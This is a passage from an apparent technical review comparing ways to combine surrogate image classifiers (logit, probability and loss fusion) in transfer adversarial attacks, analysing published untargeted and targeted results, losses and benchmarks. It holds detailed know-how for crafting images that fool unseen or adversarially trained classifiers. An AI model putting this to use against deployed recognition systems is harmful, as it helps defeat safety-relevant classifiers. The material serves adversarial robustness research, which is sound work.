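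Some of these gaps are small for a test on 1,000 images. A success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a lead of 2.6 points in a single row would not be convincing. The differences are more reliable than that figure suggests because all three rules were tested on the same images, but the paper doesn't give the image-by-image results needed to calculate how much more. The main reason to believe the ranking is that logit fusion came first in all twelve comparisons, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because every row uses the same images and mostly the same surrogates.

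In the same paper, the choice of rule also mattered less than the number of surrogates and the use of momentum. With MI-FGSM, 69.8% of the images made with the best single surrogate fooled Inception-v3, compared with 81.9% of those made with three surrogates under the worst rule. The same change added between 10 and 16 points for the other three victims. MI-FGSM with loss fusion, the weakest rule, averaged 72.6% on the victims, while I-FGSM, which lacks momentum, averaged 57.8% with logit fusion.

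### The ranking and the gradients

FGSM is the clearest test of the gradient formulas because it uses only the gradient at the unaltered photograph. Every surrogate classifies that photograph correctly, and probably usually with high confidence. The earlier example showed that probability fusion and loss fusion then both give most weight to the least confident surrogate, while logit fusion weights all three equally. With a single step, probability fusion and loss fusion should therefore perform about the same, and logit fusion should give a different result.

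The FGSM rows fit this explanation well. On every victim, probability fusion and loss fusion are within 0.6 points of each other, while logit fusion leads the better of the two by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The formulas show only that logit fusion differs from the other two at the first step by its even spread over the surrogates. They don't imply that an even spread must transfer better, but it is plausible that an image made mostly on one surrogate transfers worse than one made on three.

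Over ten steps, probability fusion and loss fusion should give different results, because only probability fusion shifts weight away from surrogates that already misclassify the image. With MI-FGSM, probability fusion beats loss fusion by 1.4 to 4.9 points on the victims. It also does better on the attacked models in all twelve rows.

Adding momentum cuts logit fusion's lead over probability fusion from 7.0 points to 3.4, but its lead over loss fusion only from 7.9 to 6.2. Of the three rules, probability fusion has the weights that change most from step to step, as it moves from one surrogate to the next. Momentum may help it more because accumulating past gradients makes the final direction reflect several surrogates, even if each gradient reflects mostly one. Recording each surrogate's share of the gradient at every step would test this guess.

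The guarantees derived earlier favour probability fusion in a long untargeted attack, and the two exceptions on the attacked models may be early signs of this advantage. With ResNet-152 held out, the three surrogates are all from the Inception family, and probability fusion fooled them almost every time in ten steps. However, differences of two or three images in a thousand are far too small to confirm the advantage.

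Logit fusion is distinctive both in weighting the surrogates evenly and in pushing them all towards the same wrong classes. Either feature would favour it, and Dong and colleagues do not report which wrong classes the models chose, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

### Faster optimisation or better transfer

Logit fusion usually fools the surrogates more often as well, so its higher success rate on the victim has two possible explanations. It may pick better directions and so make more progress in ten steps. An image that fools the surrogates more thoroughly is then more likely to fool the victim too, and an attacker could use any rule and run it for longer, since a slower one would catch up. Or logit fusion may produce images that transfer better even when the surrogates are equally fooled, in which case the choice of rule would still matter with more steps.

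There are clear signs that the slower rules, loss and probability fusion, had not finished optimizing. After ten steps of I-FGSM, loss fusion still failed in 4.5% of cases on the attacked models, to which the attacker had full access, and probability fusion failed in 3.1%. Logit fusion failed in about 0.4%. The results for FGSM, which takes a single step, also support this explanation. Its average success rate on the victim is 72% of its rate on the attacked models under logit fusion, 72% under probability fusion and 74% under loss fusion. Logit fusion therefore improves the single-step attack by about the same proportion on the victim as on the attacked models.

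The rounds with ResNet-152 held out are the best evidence that logit fusion transfers better. In those rounds, probability fusion fooled the attacked models at least as often as logit fusion did, yet logit fusion fooled the victim more often, by 2.5 points with I-FGSM and 2.6 with MI-FGSM. In the other rounds, where probability fusion lagged on the attacked models, the gap on the victim was as large as 9.4 points with I-FGSM and 4.6 with MI-FGSM. This suggests that slower progress accounts for much of probability fusion's deficit under I-FGSM, and that about 2.5 points would remain without it. One victim is weak evidence for this, however. In addition, a success rate near 100% does not measure how thoroughly an image fools a model. Two rules could both succeed 99.8% of the time while one leaves the surrogates much further from the correct answer.

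Other experiments show that a success rate near 100% on the surrogates is a poor guide to transfer. Xiong and colleagues fused the logits of four surrogates in five attacks, from plain I-FGSM to one that also averages over shifted, resized and rescaled copies of the picture. All five fooled each surrogate at least 98.7% of the time. On three adversarially trained victims, whose training data included adversarial examples, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 22.4% to 94.4%. *Strength in Numbers* gives a more extreme example from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Images made by averaging the logits of two classifiers fooled both of them every time. These images reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94% to 27%, but reduced an adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy only from 87% to 85%.

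More optimisation does not always help. With a single surrogate, Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM's success rate on other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten, presumably because the image became too specific to that surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found the same with VGG-16 as the surrogate. I-FGSM's average success rate was 36.1% with the default settings and 51.6% with the best ones, while MI-FGSM's rose only from 55.6% to 56.7%. In a related test on Google's image-recognition service, the same team used only two steps.

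With three surrogates and logit fusion, however, ten steps of I-FGSM beat the single step of FGSM on all four victims, with an average success rate of 57.8% against 40.1%. The early steps seem to help when there are several surrogates, but further steps may not. When Xiong and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on the fused logits of four surrogates for up to 90 steps (360 gradient calculations), success on adversarially trained victims gradually declined as the number of steps grew.

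A slower rule might not simply catch up if transfer rises and then falls during an attack, because a faster rule would both peak and start to decline sooner. A comparison at ten steps might measure logit fusion near its peak and loss fusion while it is still improving, or it might understate a lead that logit fusion had at step five. The available numbers are consistent with either explanation.

A third possibility is that logit fusion changes the image more than the other two rules do. All three have the same cap on how far each pixel value can move, but some may use more of it than others. A pixel value that moves up in five steps and down in five ends where it began, while one that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the full 16. Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum may help transfer partly because steadier directions produce a larger overall change. Logit fusion could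 also produce steadier directions, because its weights on the surrogates' residuals stay fixed.

One experiment could largely settle the matter:

1. Run each rule for between 1 and 100 steps, choosing the best step size for each rule.
2. After every step, record the victim's success rate and how far the surrogates are from the correct answer. The gap between the true class's logit and its strongest rival's would do as a common measure, whereas the three fused losses are not comparable with one another.
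3. Record the overall size of the alteration as well.
4. Compare the rules on the victim at points where the surrogates are equally fooled, not at equal numbers of steps.

If the three rules had the same success rate on the victim at those points, logit fusion's only advantage would be speed. If logit fusion still had a higher success rate, its images would transfer better, and the third measurement would show whether that was because it altered them more. Results would need to be recorded separately for each surrogate, because an average could hide one that the image had not yet fooled. With the four networks and 1,000 photographs of the 2017 test, the experiment would need about 3.6 million gradient calculations for each step size, which is little computation by current standards. The published curves cover only parts of this experiment. Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues varied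 the number of steps with a single surrogate, where the three rules are identical, and Xiong and colleagues varied it only for logit fusion.

### Newer surrogates and victims

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules again in 2024, with more varied networks. Their surrogates were the convolutional networks ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, which range from small to fairly large. The victims were VGG-19, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. They used MI-FGSM with cross-entropy, ten iterations and a perturbation cap of 16. Their standard test set had 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class.

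Logit fusion averaged 82.3% on the four victims. The other two rules reached 72.4% and 73.5%, so logit fusion's lead of 9 to 10 points is clearly larger than in the 2017 experiment. According to the paper's appendix, the experiments confirm that probability fusion ranks above loss fusion, but the 1.1-point difference between them in this test is weak evidence about their order. Small differences in this paper also call for some caution because its text and table do not always agree. For example, one refinement adds 1.6 points according to the text but 2.6 according to the table.

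Probability fusion and loss fusion nearly tie for last, which is closer to the FGSM results of 2017 than to the MI-FGSM results, where probability fusion was 2.8 points ahead of loss fusion on average. It is unclear why logit fusion leads by so much more here. The surrogates differ more in size, and perhaps also in confidence, which would make the gradients of probability and loss fusion more lopsided at the start. The victims are also less like the surrogates. Because the results are averaged over four victims, we can't tell whether the lead was as large on the two transformers as on the two convolutional networks.

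Attacking the surrogates in sequence, with each update based on one model's loss, did better than all three rules. It averaged 85.2%, and shuffling the order of the models raised this to 87.8%. This may help explain why loss fusion does badly. A sequential attack uses the same separate losses as loss fusion, but the attacker normalises each gradient before adding it to the others. If the attacker divides each gradient by its L1 norm, as standard MI-FGSM does, every surrogate adds the same amount to the running total, and one that the image has already fooled can no longer dominate the total. Loss fusion would then do badly because the gradients are unequal in size, not because the losses are separate.

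Part of the sequential attack's lead could also come from extra updates to the image. It is unclear from the description whether one iteration covers a single surrogate or all four in turn. If it covers all four, the sequential attack made 40 updates, compared with ten under each fusion rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tried gradient alignment, which removes any part of a model's gradient that points against the average of the others before adding the gradients up. It raised logit fusion to 83.6% and the other two rules to 74.3% and 74.8%, so conflicting directions account for little of the gap between logit fusion and the rest. Gradient alignment mostly preserves the relative sizes of the gradients, so this result is compatible with unequal sizes being the main problem.

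Transforming the picture differently for each surrogate, for instance by shifting, rotating or resizing it, had a more uneven effect. It added 4.2 points to logit fusion, taking it to 86.5%, but only 0.7 and 1.5 points to the other two rules. This may be because the transformations applied to the other surrogates have little effect when one surrogate dominates the gradient. The refinement widened the gap between the rules, so an attacker who picks a weak rule cannot rely on such additions to make up for it.

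*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 transfer attacks in a common framework, including logit fusion and loss fusion as separate entries. Both used ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 as surrogates. The untargeted attacks used cross-entropy loss on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with perturbations capped at 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale (7.65 on the 0-to-255 scale), about half the usual limit. Each attack had its own number of iterations.

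The paper plots the two rules' untargeted rates and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the exact values, but its overview of the results does not compare them. The strongest of the 98 pairs of attacks it reports combined logit fusion with SIA, an attack that applies different transformations to different parts of the picture, and averaged 78.5%. SIA averaged 77.1% when combined with CWA, a more elaborate ensemble attack that searches for flat regions of the loss where the surrogates' gradients agree. Plain logit fusion can therefore perform as well as a newer ensemble method when the attacker also varies the input, but this isn't evidence that averaging logits beats averaging losses.

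The benchmark's averages overstate transfer because each attack is averaged over 17 models that include the five surrogates. If the best pair fooled all five surrogates every time, its average of 78.5% would correspond to about 69.5% on the other twelve models. The averages would also understate the gaps between ensemble attacks, since all of these attacks would score close to 100% on the surrogates. Attacks that don't combine models had only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, so comparing them with the ensemble attacks partly measures the benefit of four more surrogates.

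Other researchers have adopted logit fusion without retesting it. Xiong and colleagues, for example, used it as their baseline, citing the 2017 paper as confirmation that it was the best rule. With MI-FGSM and three surrogates at a time, their hold-out success rates averaged 84.1%, compared with 78.8% for the same rule and almost the same networks in the 2017 experiment. This 5.3-point difference between laboratories is about as large as the differences between the rules, so comparing logit fusion's success rate in one paper with loss fusion's in another doesn't show which rule is better. That requires testing the rules side by side, and only the tests by Dong's and Zhang's teams report rates for all three.

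### White-box tests on an adversarially trained ensemble

*Strength in Numbers* studied the question from the defender's side and found that attacks using the mean margin loss across networks beat those using the largest. The margin is the difference between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. The four networks shared one design, were trained jointly on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, and classified each picture by averaging their probabilities. The attacker had full access to all four and could change each pixel value by up to 8.

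The researchers also tried picking one network at random at each step, but the mean was slightly better, provided the attack ran for enough iterations. They kept doubling the number of iterations until the ensemble's accuracy stopped falling, at about 100 iterations. The strongest attack reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 49.7%.

Under the paper's formula, the network with the largest margin is the one the image has fooled least. Using the largest margin worked poorly in these experiments, as did clipping, but these results may not apply to transfer attacks, because the attacker here needed only to make the combined prediction wrong.

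Picking one network at random at each step is a sequential attack in random order. It did slightly worse than the mean in this white-box setting, with long runs and four similar networks. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, however, attacking the surrogates in sequence was the best method on unseen victims after ten iterations. Perhaps the sequential attack has an advantage in transfer that does not help when the attacker already has full access to the models. But the two experiments also differ in loss, data and number of steps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

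The defender's choice of average made little difference. When the researchers had the same four networks average their logits instead of their probabilities, accuracy was 86.4% on unaltered pictures and 48.7% under attack, each about a point lower than before. Averaging logits let the attacker follow the gradient of the exact prediction it wanted to change, without a softmax in between. The similar results suggest that the softmax had not been hiding weaknesses from the attack. The tests can't show whether logit fusion or loss fusion works better for transfer attacks, because none of them had a separate victim model.

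### Conditions that the comparisons leave out

Dong and colleagues' networks date from 2015 to 2017, and three of the four belong to the Inception family. The round with ResNet-152 as the victim is perhaps the most realistic, because all the surrogates came from a different family than the victim. With MI-FGSM, logit fusion's lead over loss fusion was smallest in that round, at 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 when Inception-v4 was the victim. Across studies, though, the lead does not clearly shrink for unfamiliar victims, since Zhang and colleagues found a lead of 9 to 10 points with two transformers among the victims.

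Dong and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks, using six surrogates and 20 iterations of MI-FGSM for each. They fooled the networks with 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images. They only averaged logits in these tests, so the results show that such networks are harder to fool, but not whether averaging probabilities or losses would have worked better.

Both comparisons of all three rules used short runs, and the 2017 experiment weighted every surrogate equally. Equal weights may especially disadvantage loss fusion. Weights like those of Cao and colleagues, which shrink as a surrogate's loss grows, can keep surrogates that are already fooled from dominating the gradient. A fair test of where to combine the models would use the best available weights for each rule.

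Both comparisons used only cross-entropy loss, which may be their most important limitation. With a margin loss, logit fusion and loss fusion have the same gradient whenever the surrogates have the same highest-scoring wrong class, so if the curvature of cross-entropy causes the gap between the two methods, most of that gap should disappear. Repeating the 2017 experiment with an unclipped margin loss would test this. If logit fusion still led by six points, the explanation based on residuals would be wrong or at least incomplete.

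## Experiments on targeted attacks

The two tests that found logit fusion best both used untargeted attacks. Few researchers have compared the rules on targeted attacks, and their results favour loss fusion or show little difference between loss and logit fusion.

### Why the chosen class rarely transfers

In 2016, Liu and colleagues compared how well untargeted and targeted attacks transfer between ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly and picked a target class for each by hand, far in meaning from the true one. When they crafted images on one network without a target, the images fooled each of the other four at least 61% of the time. When they aimed for the target class, no other network predicted it for more than 4% of the images. Larger changes to the photographs raised that maximum only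 to 5%.

Their maps of how the networks label images on a plane through one photograph suggest a reason. Each of the five networks predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 classes across the whole plane. An untargeted attacker only has to leave the region of the true class, whose boundaries were similar in all five networks. A targeted attacker has to find the region of the target class, which most directions miss, and the victim's region for that class has to overlap with the surrogates'. On a second plane, which passed through a targeted image made on four networks, the held-out ResNet-101 also had a region for the target class, but a much smaller one.

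A single step therefore almost never works. When Dong and colleagues tried targeted FGSM on six surrogates, the attack succeeded on at most 0.5% of the images, even against the surrogates themselves.

The 2017 contest that Dong's team won showed a similar gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report, lists scores of 0.78 for the best untargeted attack and 0.40 for the best targeted one, where 1 means fooling every defence on every image. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, found that randomly distorting the picture at each step severely reduced targeted success, even on the attacked networks. The networks usually still misclassified those images, but not as the target class.

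### The 2016 experiment with several surrogates

To make the target class transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together and held out the fifth. Their stated objective averaged the four networks' probabilities and included a penalty on the size of the change, which they set to zero. They ran 100 iterations.

| Held-out network | Target class on the held-out network | Target class on the four attacked networks |
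|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 70–97% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 69–98% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 77–99% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 63–78% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 83–99% |

These images differed from the original photographs about as much as those made with the larger single-network changes, which had a success rate of at most 5%, so the improvement came from using several surrogates. The held-out ResNets were easier to attack than VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, probably because each had two closely related networks among the surrogates. With 100 images, each rate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

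The attack did not always succeed on the surrogates. VGG-16 predicted the target class for 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was a surrogate, but the other networks did so for only 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the objective does not directly push any individual network towards the target. The algebra supports this, since fully fooling one surrogate is enough to make the probability-fusion loss low.

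However, the target class was among the five highest-ranked classes on the attacked networks for at least 99% of the images. This is surprisingly high, because probability fusion gives the lagging surrogates very little gradient. The optimiser may explain it. Each surrogate's part of the gradient under probability fusion is its part under loss fusion multiplied by $r_k / w_k$. The separate Adam updates rescale each network's gradient, which removes most of that factor unless it changes quickly. The attack was therefore close to loss fusion with the gradients scaled to similar sizes, whichever loss the updates came from. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how probability fusion would perform in an attack such as MI-FGSM, which combines the gradients before normalising them. They did not try another rule.

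### Targeted attacks that only fused logits

Dong and colleagues report targeted results in an appendix, but do not compare the averaging rules there. As in their earlier test on adversarially trained networks, they averaged the logits of six surrogates with equal weights and attacked a seventh network. They ran 20 iterations and let each pixel value change by up to 48, three times the usual limit.

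| Victim | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Inception-v4 | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.9% |

Both attacks succeeded on the surrogate ensemble at least 99.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement there, although the rate for one of the surrogates may have been lower than this combined figure. Momentum roughly doubled the success rates on three of the four ordinary victims and more than tripled the rate on ResNet-152. In a second version, which limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, MI-FGSM's counterpart succeeded 17.4% to 21.8% of the time on the ordinary victims and at most 2.0% on the adversarially trained ones.

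The team's winning targeted entry in the 2017 contest also fused logits. It used two surrogates when the cap was below 8 and five otherwise, with unequal weights. It rounded the scaled gradient to whole numbers between −2 and 2 instead of taking a signed step, so some pixels could move further than others. The team had not seen its targeted attacks transfer, so it chose networks that defenders were likely to be using. Its score of 0.402 therefore depended largely on guessing those networks correctly. Huang, who averaged losses, scored 0.369, and the FatFingers team, which also combined losses, scored 0.368. The three entries also differed in their surrogates, weights and steps, so logit fusion's first place is not evidence that it is the better rule.

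Other researchers have nevertheless applied the untargeted result to targeted attacks. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) cites the finding by Dong's team that logit fusion works best, and fuses logits in its own attack.

### Loss fusion against probability fusion

The FatFingers team compared loss fusion with probability fusion in targeted attacks, using cross-entropy for both, and plotted success against the number of iterations. Loss fusion was generally more successful at the same number of iterations. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the team reasoned that the average inside the logarithm ties the networks together and makes the probability-fusion loss hard to optimise. It therefore minimised the mean of the separate losses, which is an upper bound on that loss.

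The weights $r_k$ explain more precisely why probability fusion is hard to optimise. As a realistic starting point, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that the target classes supplied with the contest's images had an average probability of 8.92 × 10⁻⁶ before the attack.

Suppose 20 equally weighted surrogates all start at this probability, and the attack raises one of them to 0.5. The other 19 together then receive 0.07% of the residual under probability fusion, compared with 97% under loss fusion. Under probability fusion, their share is still only 1.7% when the first surrogate reaches 0.99, and it reaches half when that surrogate's probability is about 0.9998. By then, the first surrogate's log-odds for the target have risen by about 20.

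The delay may be short for a single surrogate, because an attacker with full access can raise its target logit quickly. But the target probabilities of the other 19 do not then rise together. Each surrogate's weight is proportional to its own target probability, so the one with the highest probability among the 19 receives most of the remaining weight. Ten steps leave little time to work through 20 surrogates this way. The average starting probability of nine in a million may also make probability fusion look better than it is, since a few images with fairly likely targets can dominate the average while most images start lower.

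### Twenty surrogates and a margin loss

Cai and colleagues tested all three rules on targeted attacks, and their results are the main evidence against a general preference for logit fusion. They call the weighted loss "superior" to the other two rules in the main text, but in the appendix they describe its success rate more cautiously as "similar or even higher".

The attack combines surrogates with a small number of queries to the victim:

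1. Give each of the 20 surrogates a weight of 0.05.
2. Craft an image on the weighted combination, using signed steps and clipping every pixel value to within 16 of the original.
3. Send the image to the victim and stop if it predicts the target class.
4. Otherwise, pick one surrogate and craft two new images, one with its weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by the same amount.
5. Send both to the victim, keep the weights and the image that gave the lower loss there, and return to step 4 with another surrogate.

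The first query is an ordinary transfer attack with equal weights. In the main experiment, with VGG-19 as the victim and 100 images, weighted losses succeeded on 54% of the images at the first query and on 96% after 50 queries. The comparison of the three rules used the same victim, the same number of surrogates and 100 images. Cai and colleagues plot the results of this comparison but don't give the values. The plot's scale starts at about 40%, well below the 54% from the main experiment, so at least one of the other rules probably started lower than weighted losses. The algebra suggests that it was probability fusion.

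This test differs from the 2017 experiment in several ways besides the goal, and the choice of loss matters most. Cai and colleagues used the margin loss for both logit fusion and loss fusion. Those two rules have the same gradient whenever the same class has the highest non-target logit in every surrogate, so they should perform almost equally in an untargeted attack too. When they do differ, the clip in the margin loss favours loss fusion, because it can stop logit fusion while some surrogates are still short of the required margin. That is more likely with 20 varied surrogates than with three. Probability fusion used cross-entropy, so comparing it with the other two rules does not separate the effect of the rule from that of the loss.

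The queries also complicate the comparison. Fifty queries allow 24 changes of weight, barely more than one for each surrogate, and each change alters one weight by about a tenth. Such small adjustments alone probably did not raise success from 54% to 96%. The paper's listing passes the current alteration to the crafting step, so each query apparently continues from the last image instead of starting again. If each run takes ten steps, the final image could have had about 250 steps. The attacker also gets 50 attempts per image. Repeated attempts and extra steps would both help a slow rule catch up, so the success rates at the first query are the fairest comparison with the 2017 results.

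*TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks that combine surrogates in this way, found across 17 settings that refining the attacks with queries brought "little to no benefit", contrary to earlier claims. This is another reason to focus on the first query.

The remaining differences are harder to assess. Cai and colleagues used no momentum, and chose a step of 4.8 because it worked better than the usual 1.6. Larger steps push more pixel values to the cap. The surrogates also included two close relatives of the victim, VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16. A rate of 54% on 100 images has a standard error of about five points, so it would be hard to detect a difference of around six points in either direction, which is the size of logit fusion's lead over loss fusion in the untargeted MI-FGSM tests.

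The number and kind of surrogates probably matter more than how the attack combines them. On 1,000 images, an attack with 20 equally weighted surrogates and a perturbation cap of 16 had a targeted success rate of 75.5% on DenseNet-121. Dong's team never exceeded 18% with six surrogates and a cap of 48. Two of the 20 surrogates were DenseNets, and so were similar to the victim, but no published gap between fusion rules is nearly as large as the difference between these two results.

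### Why cross-entropy stalls

Targeted attacks usually need many iterations, and cross-entropy becomes a poor loss function in long attacks. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the logits of 50 images during an attack on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the gap between the target's logit and those of the other classes grew rapidly in the first few iterations and then levelled off. After that, the target's logit and the other classes' logits fell together.

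Weng and colleagues attribute this to a vanishing gradient. Against a single rival class, a logit lead of 6 gives the target a probability of 0.998, and a lead of 10 brings that probability within 0.000045 of 1. But a shrinking gradient cannot by itself stall an attack on one surrogate, because signed steps don't depend on its size. Weng and colleagues rely on this property elsewhere in the paper.

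The direction of the residual may explain more. Dividing it by $1 - p_y$ leaves −1 for the target and

$$\frac{p_j}{1 - p_y} = \frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_{i \ne y} e^{l_i}}$$

for each rival j. These rival entries are a softmax over the rivals alone, so they don't shrink as the target's probability approaches 1. They mostly fall on whichever rival is currently strongest. An attack that lowers one rival may only bring another to the front, and successive steps could then partly cancel. This is a guess, but it fits the levelling-off better than size alone does.

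The logit loss avoids both problems because its residual is always −1 for the target and zero for every other class. The margin loss has a residual of constant size until the target's lead reaches the clip, but it still lowers only the strongest rival. A temperature of 5 reduces a lead of 10 to a lead of 2, which leaves a residual of 0.12 against one rival. It also spreads the rival part of the residual over more classes. At very high temperatures, every class has nearly the same probability and the rivals' contributions almost cancel, leaving the gradient of the logit loss.

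Weng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with a perturbation cap of 16 and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows targeted success rates on DenseNet-121 for adversarial images they crafted on ResNet-50.

| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
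| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 100 | 30.0% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

As expected from the algebra, a temperature of 100 performs almost the same as the logit loss. The gap between ordinary cross-entropy and the logit loss is 4 points after 20 iterations but 29 points after 300. This may be why Cai and colleagues found similar results with cross-entropy and the margin loss, since their attack on each image starts with a short run.

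The choice of loss matters most for unlikely targets. When Weng and colleagues targeted the class that ranked second on the original picture, attacks using cross-entropy succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% with a temperature of 5. When they targeted the lowest-ranked class, the rates were 7.0% and 58.8%.

The best temperature depends on the surrogate. For images crafted on VGG-16, a temperature of 5 raised success on DenseNet-121 from 0.3% to 7.8%, but the logit loss reached 13.9%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success never exceeded 4% on any victim, whichever loss was used. To avoid choosing a temperature, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. This keeps the target's probability below 0.73, however far its logit leads the others.

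### Several surrogates with the newer losses

Weng and colleagues then attacked three of four networks at a time (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3) and held out the fourth. Ordinary cross-entropy did poorly. The logit loss did better, and a temperature of 5 and the adaptive scaling both did better than the logit loss. Po+Trip, an earlier targeted loss based on a different measure of distance, did worst, although it had often beaten cross-entropy when there was only one surrogate.

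The surrogates had equal weights, but the paper does not specify whether these applied to logits, probabilities or losses. With the logit loss, averaging logits is equivalent to averaging losses because the loss is linear in the logits. With cross-entropy, the two differ by an amount that depends on the temperature. The table shows how each rule divides the residual between two surrogates with two classes each, where the target logit leads by 8 in one and trails by 2 in the other.

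| Temperature | Loss fusion: fooled surrogate / other surrogate | Logit fusion: fooled surrogate / other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% / 99.96% | 50% / 50% |
| 5 | 22% / 78% | 50% / 50% |
| 20 | 43% / 57% | 50% / 50% |

If Weng and colleagues fused losses, a temperature of 5 made the attack put more weight on surrogates it had already fooled, and success on the held-out network still improved. That would mean increasing the target's lead on those surrogates helps more than concentrating on the ones not yet fooled. If they fused logits, the temperature did not affect the balance between surrogates, and the improvement came entirely from avoiding the stall. In both cases, their results show that the loss matters in targeted attacks with several surrogates, but not which fusion rule is better.

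The targeted results in *BlackboxBench* cannot settle the question either, because Zheng and colleagues use the logit loss for targeted attacks. With equal weights and otherwise identical settings, their entries for logit fusion and loss fusion would then be the same attack. Although they give targeted attacks more iterations and a larger cap, most of the attacks in the benchmark still failed to produce the target class on other networks. The most successful was Bayesian Attack, which samples many variants of one fine-tuned surrogate instead of combining separately trained networks.

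### How much depends on the goal, and how much on the loss

The direct comparisons differ in both the goal and the loss:

| Test | Goal | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Untargeted | Cross-entropy | Logit fusion first, probability fusion usually second |
| Zhang and colleagues | Untargeted | Cross-entropy | Logit fusion first, the other two nearly level |
| FatFingers | Targeted | Cross-entropy | Loss fusion ahead of probability fusion |
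| Cai and colleagues | Targeted | Margin loss, but cross-entropy for probability fusion | Loss fusion level with the others or ahead |

Whether probability fusion or loss fusion works better does seem to depend on the attack's goal. Dong's team and FatFingers both used cross-entropy and got opposite results, as expected from the algebra. Probability fusion neglects surrogates that are already fooled in an untargeted attack, but ones that are not yet fooled in a targeted attack. The evidence is modest, since the untargeted gap was small and the FatFingers comparison is a single plot. Still, it counts against the general ranking by Zhang and colleagues, who place probability fusion above loss fusion. Their derivation is for untargeted attacks, but the same formulas apply to targeted ones with the sign reversed and the target in place of the true class, so their argument would imply the same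 ranking for both goals.

For logit fusion and loss fusion, the effects of the goal and the loss are harder to separate. Cai and colleagues changed both, and the margin loss alone could account for most of the disagreement with the 2017 result. None of these teams reports a targeted comparison of the two rules with cross-entropy. Algebraically, loss fusion has an advantage in that setting once some surrogates predict the target and others do not. However, the high success rates of Dong's team on the surrogate ensemble suggest that logit fusion may leave few surrogates that do not predict the target. Which rule is better may matter little in practice, because the two should differ most with cross-entropy at a temperature of 1 or below, and those settings did worst in the long targeted attacks by Weng and colleagues on ResNet-50.

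## When surrogates differ in logit or gradient size

Surrogates with equal weights can still differ in how much they influence the image. In the earlier example with three surrogates, logit fusion gave each one a third of the residual. But the pixel gradient multiplies that residual by the matrix $G_k$, which can be much larger for one network than for another. This difference, called a gradient-scale mismatch, affects the three fusion rules very differently.

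### Where the differences come from

The scale of a classifier's logits depends largely on how it was trained. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. With label smoothing, a common training recipe that aims for a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a finite lead, which is about 9.1 for 1,000 classes.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how much the training loss can change the scale of the logits. It compares small predictive-coding networks, which learn by reducing prediction errors layer by layer. Their logit vectors had an average length of 11.5 when trained with cross-entropy and 0.78 when trained with squared error. Length is an imperfect measure of scale, because adding a constant to every logit changes it without changing any probability. Logit margins are unaffected by such a constant, and they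 averaged 2.69 with cross-entropy and 0.49 with squared error, a factor of 5.5.

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers differ in how widely their logits are spread. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) plotted the standard deviation of the logits for 1,000 images and found that it was larger for some convolutional networks than for others. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 had similar spreads, and they suggest this may be why attacks transfer well between the two.

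Input gradients can differ even when the logits match. Suppose two surrogates both give the true class a logit 2 higher than the next highest. Changing every pixel value by 1 in the worst direction might reduce this lead by 0.5 in one network and by 2 in the other. The second network's gradient would then be four times as large. Adversarial training probably widens such differences, since it trains a network to keep its output steady when the image changes slightly.

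The losses can also have different ranges. This is uncommon among classifiers, which nearly all use cross-entropy, but object detectors have to locate objects as well as classify them, and each design has its own loss. Faster R-CNN, for example, adds up losses for the class, the position of the box and an earlier stage that proposes regions, while the YOLO detectors have no such stage. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, but adding a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so a large loss doesn't necessarily have a large gradient.

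### Shifting and stretching the logits

Adding a constant $c$ to all of a surrogate's logits doesn't change its probabilities, because every term in the softmax is multiplied by $e^c$, which cancels. The gradient doesn't change either, even if $c$ depends on the image, because the entries of the residual sum to zero. Under logit fusion, the shift adds $w_k c$ to every averaged logit and cancels in the same way.

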